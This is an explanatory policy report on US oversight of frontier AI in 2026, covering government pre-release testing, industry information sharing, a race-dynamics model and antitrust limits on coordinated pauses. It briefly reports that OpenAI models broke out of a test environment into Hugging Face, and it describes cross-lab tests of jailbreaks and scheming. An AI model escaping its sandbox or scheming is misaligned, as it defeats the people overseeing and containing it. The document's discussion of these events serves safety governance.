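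In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the framework's secrecy. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the group's allegation that the framework could hide corruption and the manipulation of AI systems. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and listed several open questions, including which models it covers, who has access to the text and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

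### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together created a licence, though no single step did. He says the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who can use it early and influences when the public gets it. The action against Anthropic, he argues, turned every later request into an implied threat.

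Conner worries most about abuse. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk. Under secret rules, he argues, a president could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's, or give only one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He also concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

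Some commentators on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result looked likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Because critics across the political spectrum agree, the label is less likely to reflect only dislike of Trump.

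The administration notes that the order forbids reading section 3 as a licensing power, and officials insist that testing and meetings are voluntary. It argues that early access gives the government and the operators of critical systems time to repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to find them. It adds that the approach doesn't require new legislation, which Congress might take years to pass while models improve every few months.

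The purpose is good, but it is unclear whether companies are free to refuse. The evidence for Conner's description comes mainly from June and July, when the government removed one company's models and another company delayed a launch until officials were satisfied. Both happened before the framework existed, so the framework could have replaced improvised demands with a set procedure, but as long as its text is secret, the administration can't show that it did.

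Heath is less inclined to see the developers as victims. He considers the order typical of an administration that prefers broad executive discretion to ordinary rulemaking and court review. The largest companies may like this approach because they helped design the framework, can hope to shape decisions through personal access to the White House, and gain an advantage over smaller rivals from a label such as "trusted partner". Heath cites a law firm that was soon urging clients to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of being selected. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which his essay doesn't discuss, is hard to see as favouring an insider, but broad discretion also allows the government to punish a company it recently favoured.

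In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order provides the framework for a workable system but erred by not making it mandatory. A mandatory scheme would at least reach developers that expect bad results and would prefer not to be tested. Heath disagrees because he thinks compulsion would lock in the leading companies' advantages.

Both could be right, depending on what the law contained. If Congress only made the present framework compulsory, developers would lose the freedom to refuse without gaining known terms or a way to contest decisions. Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic made a compatible proposal on the day it lost its models. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,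 but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposes changes that would keep the scheme voluntary. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check for mistakes. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those organisations do.

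Published criteria would directly improve the terms and let a small company see whether it qualified. The assessors would help less with contesting decisions. They would give developers a second technical opinion, but developers would still have no way to appeal. Liu counts the assessors' existing relationships with national security agencies as an advantage, but a centre that depends on government contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that it is wrong.

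### Testing across borders

When a developer agrees to let several governments test a model, one of them may object to the others' access. On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the GPT-5.6 request.

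A senior administration official explained to Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and that it should go first "because they're American companies". The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the British institute had helped test Fable 5 before its June launch, in the same weeks as the US government. The official's statement could still be accurate if the US government received the model a few days earlier, but the September request clearly went further in practice.

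Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The company wrote that it was working with the government to give other partners access as quickly as possible. It declined to comment to Politico on the request, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

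Testing a model before other governments do has some security value. If a new model is unusually good at hacking, every government will want to fix its own networks before others can probe them. But two institutes testing at the same time can catch each other's mistakes before release. If the United States uses its full 30 days and the launch date doesn't move, Britain may get the model only when the public does.

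The request lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed it, and Reuters relayed that report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the reversal followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

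In this case, an allied government successfully contested a decision through diplomatic channels, but a developer couldn't count on the same route, nor could a country with less influence in Washington. The August framework apparently didn't settle the matter, because Axios reported at the time that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

Both governments have since moved towards compulsory incident reporting, but not compulsory access. Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher reported that Narayan planned to tighten the rules requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. Neither measure, as described, would entitle the British institute to see an unreleased model. Its access still depends on the developers' consent and on the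 US government not objecting again.

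## How developers share safety and compliance information with one another

A developer's rivals can often make better use of its safety findings than a government can. They run similar systems, so a trick that gets past one company's safeguards may also get past theirs, and their engineers may be able to fix the weakness the same day. But companies are reluctant to tell competitors about their own failures.

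### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main organised channel between frontier developers is their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 all of them signed a voluntary agreement to share certain safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what it should cover and what legal protection they needed. The agreement has three categories:

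- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) or corrupted training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to design tests or to detect attacks.

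The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned a pilot with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on it in May. The pilot could fill a large gap in the exchange's coverage, since neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

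Outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works. The update doesn't give the number of warnings, an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning, or any indication of whether some members receive much more information than they share. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of the arrangement's implementation and use unclear, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how it operates. Publishing the number of jailbreaks exchanged in a year would be of little use to an attacker, though the Forum has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret.

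### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. It defines information sharing as a continuing exchange in which participants both give and receive information, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, normally because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, which is mainly the responsibility of the developer concerned.

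OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Stopping the intrusion was incident response, and telling the EU AI Office about it was incident reporting. Explaining to Google and Anthropic how the models got out of their test environment, so that both companies could check their own, would be information sharing.

The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary information sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting, and it told a government workshop in May that it isn't involved in the latter. It argues that companies will tell one another less if a confidential warning can trigger a legal duty to report. It would leave near misses and minor incidents to voluntary channels and limit mandatory reports to clearly defined events. The argument is reasonable, but the Forum depends on support from companies that would have less to report under such rules. If companies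 discuss near misses only among themselves, officials won't notice when one company has had most of them.

The brief also warns against deadlines that force companies to report an incident before they understand its cause. This objection is weak against New York's 72-hour rule, which requires few details, but stronger against the EU's code of practice, which calls for an account of the chain of events within days.

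### What the agreement leaves out

All three of the Forum's categories cover information about threats, so a company could share everything the agreement covers without revealing whether it follows its own safety framework.

| What a member might share | What rivals still wouldn't know |
|---|---|
| A prompt that defeats its safeguards | Whether it ran the tests it had promised before release |
| Signs that someone is trying to steal a model | Whether it protects its weights as its framework requires |
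| A finding that a model can plan a cyberattack | Whether it then added the safeguards its framework calls for |

The Forum's list of permitted uses allows a member to use shared information to improve its own compliance procedures. That may help a company that receives a warning follow its rules, but it gives the other members no evidence about whether the sender complies with the rules that apply to it.

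Developers can learn from such evidence because, as Kolt and colleagues point out, information about incidents can show where safety measures fail. They also need it if they want to slow down together. By August 2026 the frontier developers had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That month OpenAI paused some work on its models, while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A company that gives up months of progress will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to the same agreement, which it can't learn from a collection of jailbreaks.

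### Frameworks, common formats and incident accounts

Developers learn most of what they know about one another's compliance from public safety frameworks and system cards. Comparing companies is hard when each uses its own tests and categories, so common formats would help. The Frontier Model Forum published briefs in early 2025 on thresholds for safety frameworks and on reporting tiers for biological safety tests. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a statement to Congress by the Forum's executive director, reports that a US standards body was also drafting a standard for managing frontier AI risks in May 2026. Even with a shared format, readers would have to trust that the reported results are accurate.

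Incident reports that companies publish as warnings can also contain compliance information. Axios reports that every major AI developer had disclosed cyber incidents by August 2026. In Anthropic's case, the models had internet access by accident at a stage of testing when they weren't supposed to have it, but they hadn't broken out of their test environment. Other developers could learn from this that one of Anthropic's controls had failed and that they should check their own network settings.

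### The 2025 tests of each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which let each company examine the other's safety work without relying on the other's account of it. Each ran its own internal tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models.

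One group of tests examined whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores for protecting a secret password. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, although in one scenario they roughly matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. In tests of factual accuracy without web browsing, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. The OpenAI models refused less often but made up more answers. In tests for scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended goals, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

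Both companies found that general chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse than models that reason before answering, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's criticisms generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. That is reassuring about OpenAI's own testing, but it also means the exercise uncovered few problems that were new to the company.

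The scores don't support a ranking of the two companies. In one test, for example, OpenAI gave Claude hostile conversations that people had developed by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude did better than o3, but an attack designed for one model may miss the weaknesses of another. OpenAI also cautioned that the tests were deliberately difficult and did not reflect how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

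The exercise produced only a little compliance information. It could confirm or contradict a company's claims about a released model, but it could not show whether the company had done the reviews it promised before release. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, hoped to make this kind of collaboration more regular, according to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched a newer model, GPT-5. Testing before release would be more useful because a company could still act on the results, but it would give a competitor an early look at the next product.

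### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which encourages AI companies to alert one another to serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies, with more endorsements to come. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies.

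In the text's passage on alerts, the signatories first say they "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The detail that follows is much weaker, and a company could comply with it without ever sending an alert. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information, including between AI companies, about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and early signs of serious harm. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

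The signatories made a firmer promise on evaluations, agreeing to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which would help rivals compare results. But the text sets no date for either, and companies will presumably have a large say in what counts as sensitive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked teeth. Of the Forum's six members, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it.

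### Model copying by Chinese competitors

Developers have cooperated more readily against a threat to their business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models legitimately, but the companies were trying to detect "adversarial" distillation, which breaks their terms of service.

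Meserole argued to Congress in June that distillation poses a safety risk because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. A copy may therefore help with a cyberattack when the original would refuse. If the copier then publishes the weights, anyone can use them. This is a serious concern for models with dangerous abilities. But a copy may also lack safeguards because the copier didn't want them, and a responsible copier could add its own.

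The commercial motive is just as plain. A company that spends billions of dollars developing a model doesn't want a competitor to reproduce much of it cheaply. In September OpenAI publicly accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of widespread copying (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). American developers also benefit from Chinese work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that some prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. This differs from secretly copying a closed model because the Chinese developers released theirs for others to use.

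Safety doesn't seem to be the companies' only purpose in sharing information about copying. Bloomberg describes the exchange as covering copying that violates the terms of service, which can include copying a model's harmless skills. If safety were the only purpose, the companies would concentrate on copies with dangerous abilities, whoever made them. The exchange may well make people safer anyway, because information about suspicious accounts can also help with safety. But it is poor evidence that developers would share something embarrassing, because a company that reports an attempt to copy its model appears as the victim.

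The exchange may have protected some participants better than others. In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to copy Google's models because OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder to copy. Either the warnings didn't give Google what it needed, or Google acted on them more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

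### When knowing more about rivals raises the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Felstead cites the paper in support of collaboration because it found that enmity between teams can increase the danger. But the paper is less favourable to openness, because it also found that sharing information can make developers less careful.

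In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.2 has an 80% chance of causing one.

A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

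Suppose two teams with full enmity have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, and both know it. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 1.0. The other team can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, and a nearly 30% chance of success is better than the certainty of getting nothing. To be secure, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, where its score of 1.3 matches the most the other team can score with no safety at all. Because the race is close, the risk rises to 80%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could have taken every precaution and still won.

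Armstrong and his co-authors compared three information conditions. In the table, *n* is the number of teams, *c* is the winner's capability and *d* is its lead over the second team. Safety can't exceed 1. The percentages are the average risks the formulas give for two teams.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk if *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Risk if *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Risk if *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
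| Nothing about capabilities | *μ* / (*ne*) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | *c* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*) | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | *d* / *e* | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In all three cases, the race is safest when teams don't know how close it is, because only a team that knows the race is close can tell that a small cut in safety would change the result.

Real developers know roughly how capable their own models are, so the change from the second row to the third matters more to them. Learning about rivals raises the risk from 33% to 42% in one case, makes no difference in another, and lowers it from 56% to 42% in a third case, where the teams are less hostile. The model therefore supports only the conclusion that revealing capabilities *can* raise the risk.

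Sharing safety methods has a different effect. A shared method that halves how much safety slows every team is equivalent to doubling *μ*. With full enmity and known capabilities, this lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. This would not hold if the method also made models more capable and so helped a trailing team catch up.

Both teams would do at least as well if they agreed to take full precautions, but the team that was behind would be tempted to cut its precautions secretly and win. Sharing compliance information could also help make such an agreement work, by letting each team check the other's precautions.

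Of the Forum's three categories, capabilities of concern come closest to the risk described in the model. A company that tells its rivals that an unreleased model can carry out a difficult cyberattack also reveals something about its position in the race. Rivals may already be able to guess much of this. Meserole noted that in early 2025 researchers had forecast a score of 87% on a software engineering test for early 2026. The leading models then scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. The public trend was a good guide to the field's progress but not to Anthropic's lead. The Forum could reduce this problem by describing the danger and the defence without sharing detailed scores or release plans.

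The result assumes that one team wins everything, that safety always slows a team down, and that teams choose once, without any way to enforce an agreement. Today, several companies sell comparable AI models and compete again every few months. Some customers will also pay for reliability, so safety can help a company win. The assumptions would fit better if one developer believed that a short lead in automating AI research would become permanent. The model doesn't show how likely that is, and its percentages aren't estimates of any real danger.

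### How US nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear operators have exchanged compliance information for decades. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every American commercial nuclear plant operator belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees of other operators inspects each plant, watches its employees at work and rates it from 1 (best) to 5.

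The plant's managers and others in the industry can see the ratings, but the public can't. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described a closed annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's ratings by name. Executives with poorly rated plants had to sit among the peers whose opinions mattered most. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums, and government inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read the reports.

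The executives have a strong reason to care about one another's plants, because a bad accident at one could turn the public and the regulator against them all. But embarrassment isn't always enough, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, private pressure worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator shut it after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's recovery plan, and the company's two top executives left within months.

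AI developers lack most of what makes this system work:

- They compete directly for customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn trade secrets. Most nuclear operators had local monopolies when they founded INPO, although the reviews continued after some states introduced competition.
- They have no shared scale for safety, whereas nuclear inspectors can compare unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses.
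- Their membership is incomplete, so a careless company can stay outside the Forum.
- No US regulator has a clear legal power to stop a developer's training run because its safety practices are poor.
- No common insurer charges them more for a bad review.

Developers only partly share a fear of a common disaster. A serious incident at one company could lead to strict rules for all of them, but a smaller one might just send that company's customers to its rivals.

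An industry standards organisation could supply part of this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported the concern, shared by Trump's adviser David Sacks, that stricter scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. A testing body controlled by those companies would raise the same concern, so it would need members and judges from outside those companies.

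The Forum could adopt one of INPO's practices without waiting for an agreed measure of safety. INPO circulates lessons from incidents, and its inspectors later check whether each plant has acted on them. Similarly, an outside evaluator could wait three months after Forum members share a jailbreak, then test whether it still works on their released models. The results would show which companies act on warnings without revealing anything about their unreleased models.

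## What competition law allows developers to share

The members of the Frontier Model Forum compete with one another, so they needed lawyers as well as safety experts to draw up their information-sharing agreement. Competition law (called antitrust law in the US) limits what competitors may agree to and makes some of their conversations legally risky. For example, companies meeting to discuss a dangerous model can easily end up discussing when each plans to launch its next one.

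### Why conversations between rivals are risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't defend them by showing that they were harmless or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm.

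Exchanging information is not in itself an agreement to do any of these things, and courts usually judge it under the rule of reason. But it can help companies coordinate without an agreement, and a plaintiff can use it as evidence of one. For example, a developer may plan a price cut because it expects a rival to make one. If the rival reveals that it will hold its price until June, the developer can do the same.

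Felstead's 2025 paper identifies four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could cause trouble.

| Concern | What it might look like among AI developers | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting output | Agreeing to pause development, delay releases or cap what models can do | Often illegal per se |
| Fixing prices | Agreeing on a minimum price for safer models, to pay for safety research | Illegal per se |
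| Dividing markets | One company serves businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work | Illegal per se |
| Sharing sensitive information | Revealing launch dates or pricing plans while discussing an unreleased model | Usually the rule of reason |

Felstead doubts that most safety cooperation would break the law. Testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. A company's lawyers may still advise against them, because an antitrust case can last for years and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its damages. Even if the federal government chose not to sue, the risk would remain, because state attorneys general and customers can also sue.

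### Warning a rival about a jailbreak or a failed test

Suppose developer A tells developer B about a prompt that makes A's released model help users break into a bank's network. The legal risk is small, because B can use the prompt to test its own filters but learns nothing about A's prices or plans. The risk would grow if the two companies also agreed to delay releasing their next models until both had fixed the weakness.

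Suppose developer A tells developer B that an unreleased model has failed a safety test because it gave too much help with biological weapons. B learns what to look for in its own models, but it also learns that A has a new model and will probably launch it late. If A needs three months for repairs, B can postpone an upgrade or a price cut that it had planned in response to A's launch. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and ask whether B needed everything A told it.

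A could reduce the risk by describing the test and the failure but leaving out the model's other scores and its release schedule. It could also wait until the repaired model was on sale, but by then B might have released a model with the same fault.

Compliance information is often sensitive because it can reveal a developer's commercial plans. Suppose developer A tells a competitor, B, whether it has finished the tests its safety framework requires before a model's release. The answer is evidence of compliance, but it also helps B estimate the launch date. The same question carries much less risk if B asks it about a model that A launched last year.

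A former rule for American hospitals gives an idea of what enforcers have considered safe. Until 2023, the US agencies would not normally challenge a survey of hospital prices or wages if it met three conditions:

- an independent body ran the survey
- the data were more than three months old
- each published figure combined answers from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of it

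The agencies have withdrawn that rule, which never covered AI, but its conditions still suggest how to design a safer exchange. Combining answers helps only if enough companies take part, because two companies that see their average can each work out the other's answer. The Forum has six members, so at least five would have to answer to meet the old standard. An independent body also has to keep the individual answers to itself, because passing A's launch plans to B would have the same effect as A sharing them directly.

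### Agreeing to delay a release

An agreement between A and B to hold back new models until they pass a safety threshold is much riskier than either warning, because it limits what the companies sell. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a coordinated pause as possibly the most valuable safety measure open to the industry and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A company that paused alone would mostly just lose its lead. Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

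Felstead applies competition law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on which parties make which commitments.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
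|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to test, notify one another and pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still limits another's output |
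| Legal requirement | A law orders developers to pause | None from complying with the law |

OpenAI's charter shows how close acting alone can come to making an agreement. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before it does, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, so Felstead thinks the arrangement might be an illegal agreement to limit output.

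Making a pause more effective also makes it harder to defend in court. Developers will trust a pause more if it includes firm promises, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties for cheating. As Felstead points out, a plaintiff could use those features to prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. No company would want to be the first to test a similar defence for AI, though Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic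 and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them.

A case against European carmakers shows why courts distrust agreements of this kind. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on the cleaning of diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to clean it better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on this. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers could similarly use talks about a common safety threshold to agree that nobody will exceed it. The Commission did accept some of the carmakers' technical cooperation, such as their work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

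### Existing guidance

US guidance is clearest for cybersecurity. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning applies to information about most jailbreaks, but the statement doesn't cover AI safety tests.

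Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. It does not allow them to fix prices, divide markets or exchange information about future competitive plans. A jailbreak that attackers use to steal customers' data would probably qualify as a cyber threat indicator. One that produces instructions for a nerve agent is less likely to, because it endangers people rather than a computer system.

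The exemption also lasts only as long as the act, which Congress let expire on 30 September 2025 and then revived through temporary extensions. The first extension lasted less than three months, so a company has to check that the exemption is in force before relying on it.

For cooperation in general, companies could once rely on the agencies' 2000 collaboration guidelines, which created "safety zones" for joint projects very unlikely to harm competition. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent groups outside the project could do similar work. A joint research project between OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified under the second zone by citing Google, Meta and xAI as the outside groups. A project with all five would have had trouble finding three comparable outsiders, so the companies would have lost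 this protection as they approached the full participation that a pause needs.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the agencies said the guidelines no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the following month, later said the agencies had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on a replacement, including on how companies share information and data.

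Several respondents wanted protection for safety cooperation between AI developers. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, suggested returning to the presumption that joint research is lawful unless it comes close to creating a monopoly or duopoly. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

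### The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He wanted the US government to mediate "or at least enable" talks between developers, and acknowledged that antitrust law might be an obstacle. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in California on behalf of all paying users. The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims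 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement. Public support from the leaders of three rival companies within a day is some evidence of one, but a person can support a proposal without promising to carry it out. Amodei's request that the government enable talks also suggests he thought the real negotiations had not begun. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit shows that developers' fear of private plaintiffs is realistic.

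US officials reacted coolly to the request for protection. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought new rules would keep out challengers while the exemption let established companies cooperate. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

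Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, also defended competition. The article included a senior US official's comment that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them. EU law has a general exemption for joint research, but it does not cover agreements to limit output, so it would help little with a pause.

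### Would a safe harbour help?

Supporters of a safe harbour from antitrust law argue that legal uncertainty stops companies from cooperating on safety. Felstead cites Anthropic's requests for clearer guidance. But OpenAI and Anthropic had no special exemption when they tested each other's models in 2025, and neither did the Forum's members when they signed their sharing agreement. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep secrets and may find it convenient to blame antitrust law. The argument for a safe harbour is more convincing for a coordinated pause, which carries much greater legal risk.

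Opponents fear that an antitrust exemption would protect a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts on a panel consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

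A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this option. It carries little risk of protecting a cartel, because officials examine a specific plan and can change their minds later. But a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit, and new guidelines wouldn't bind them either.

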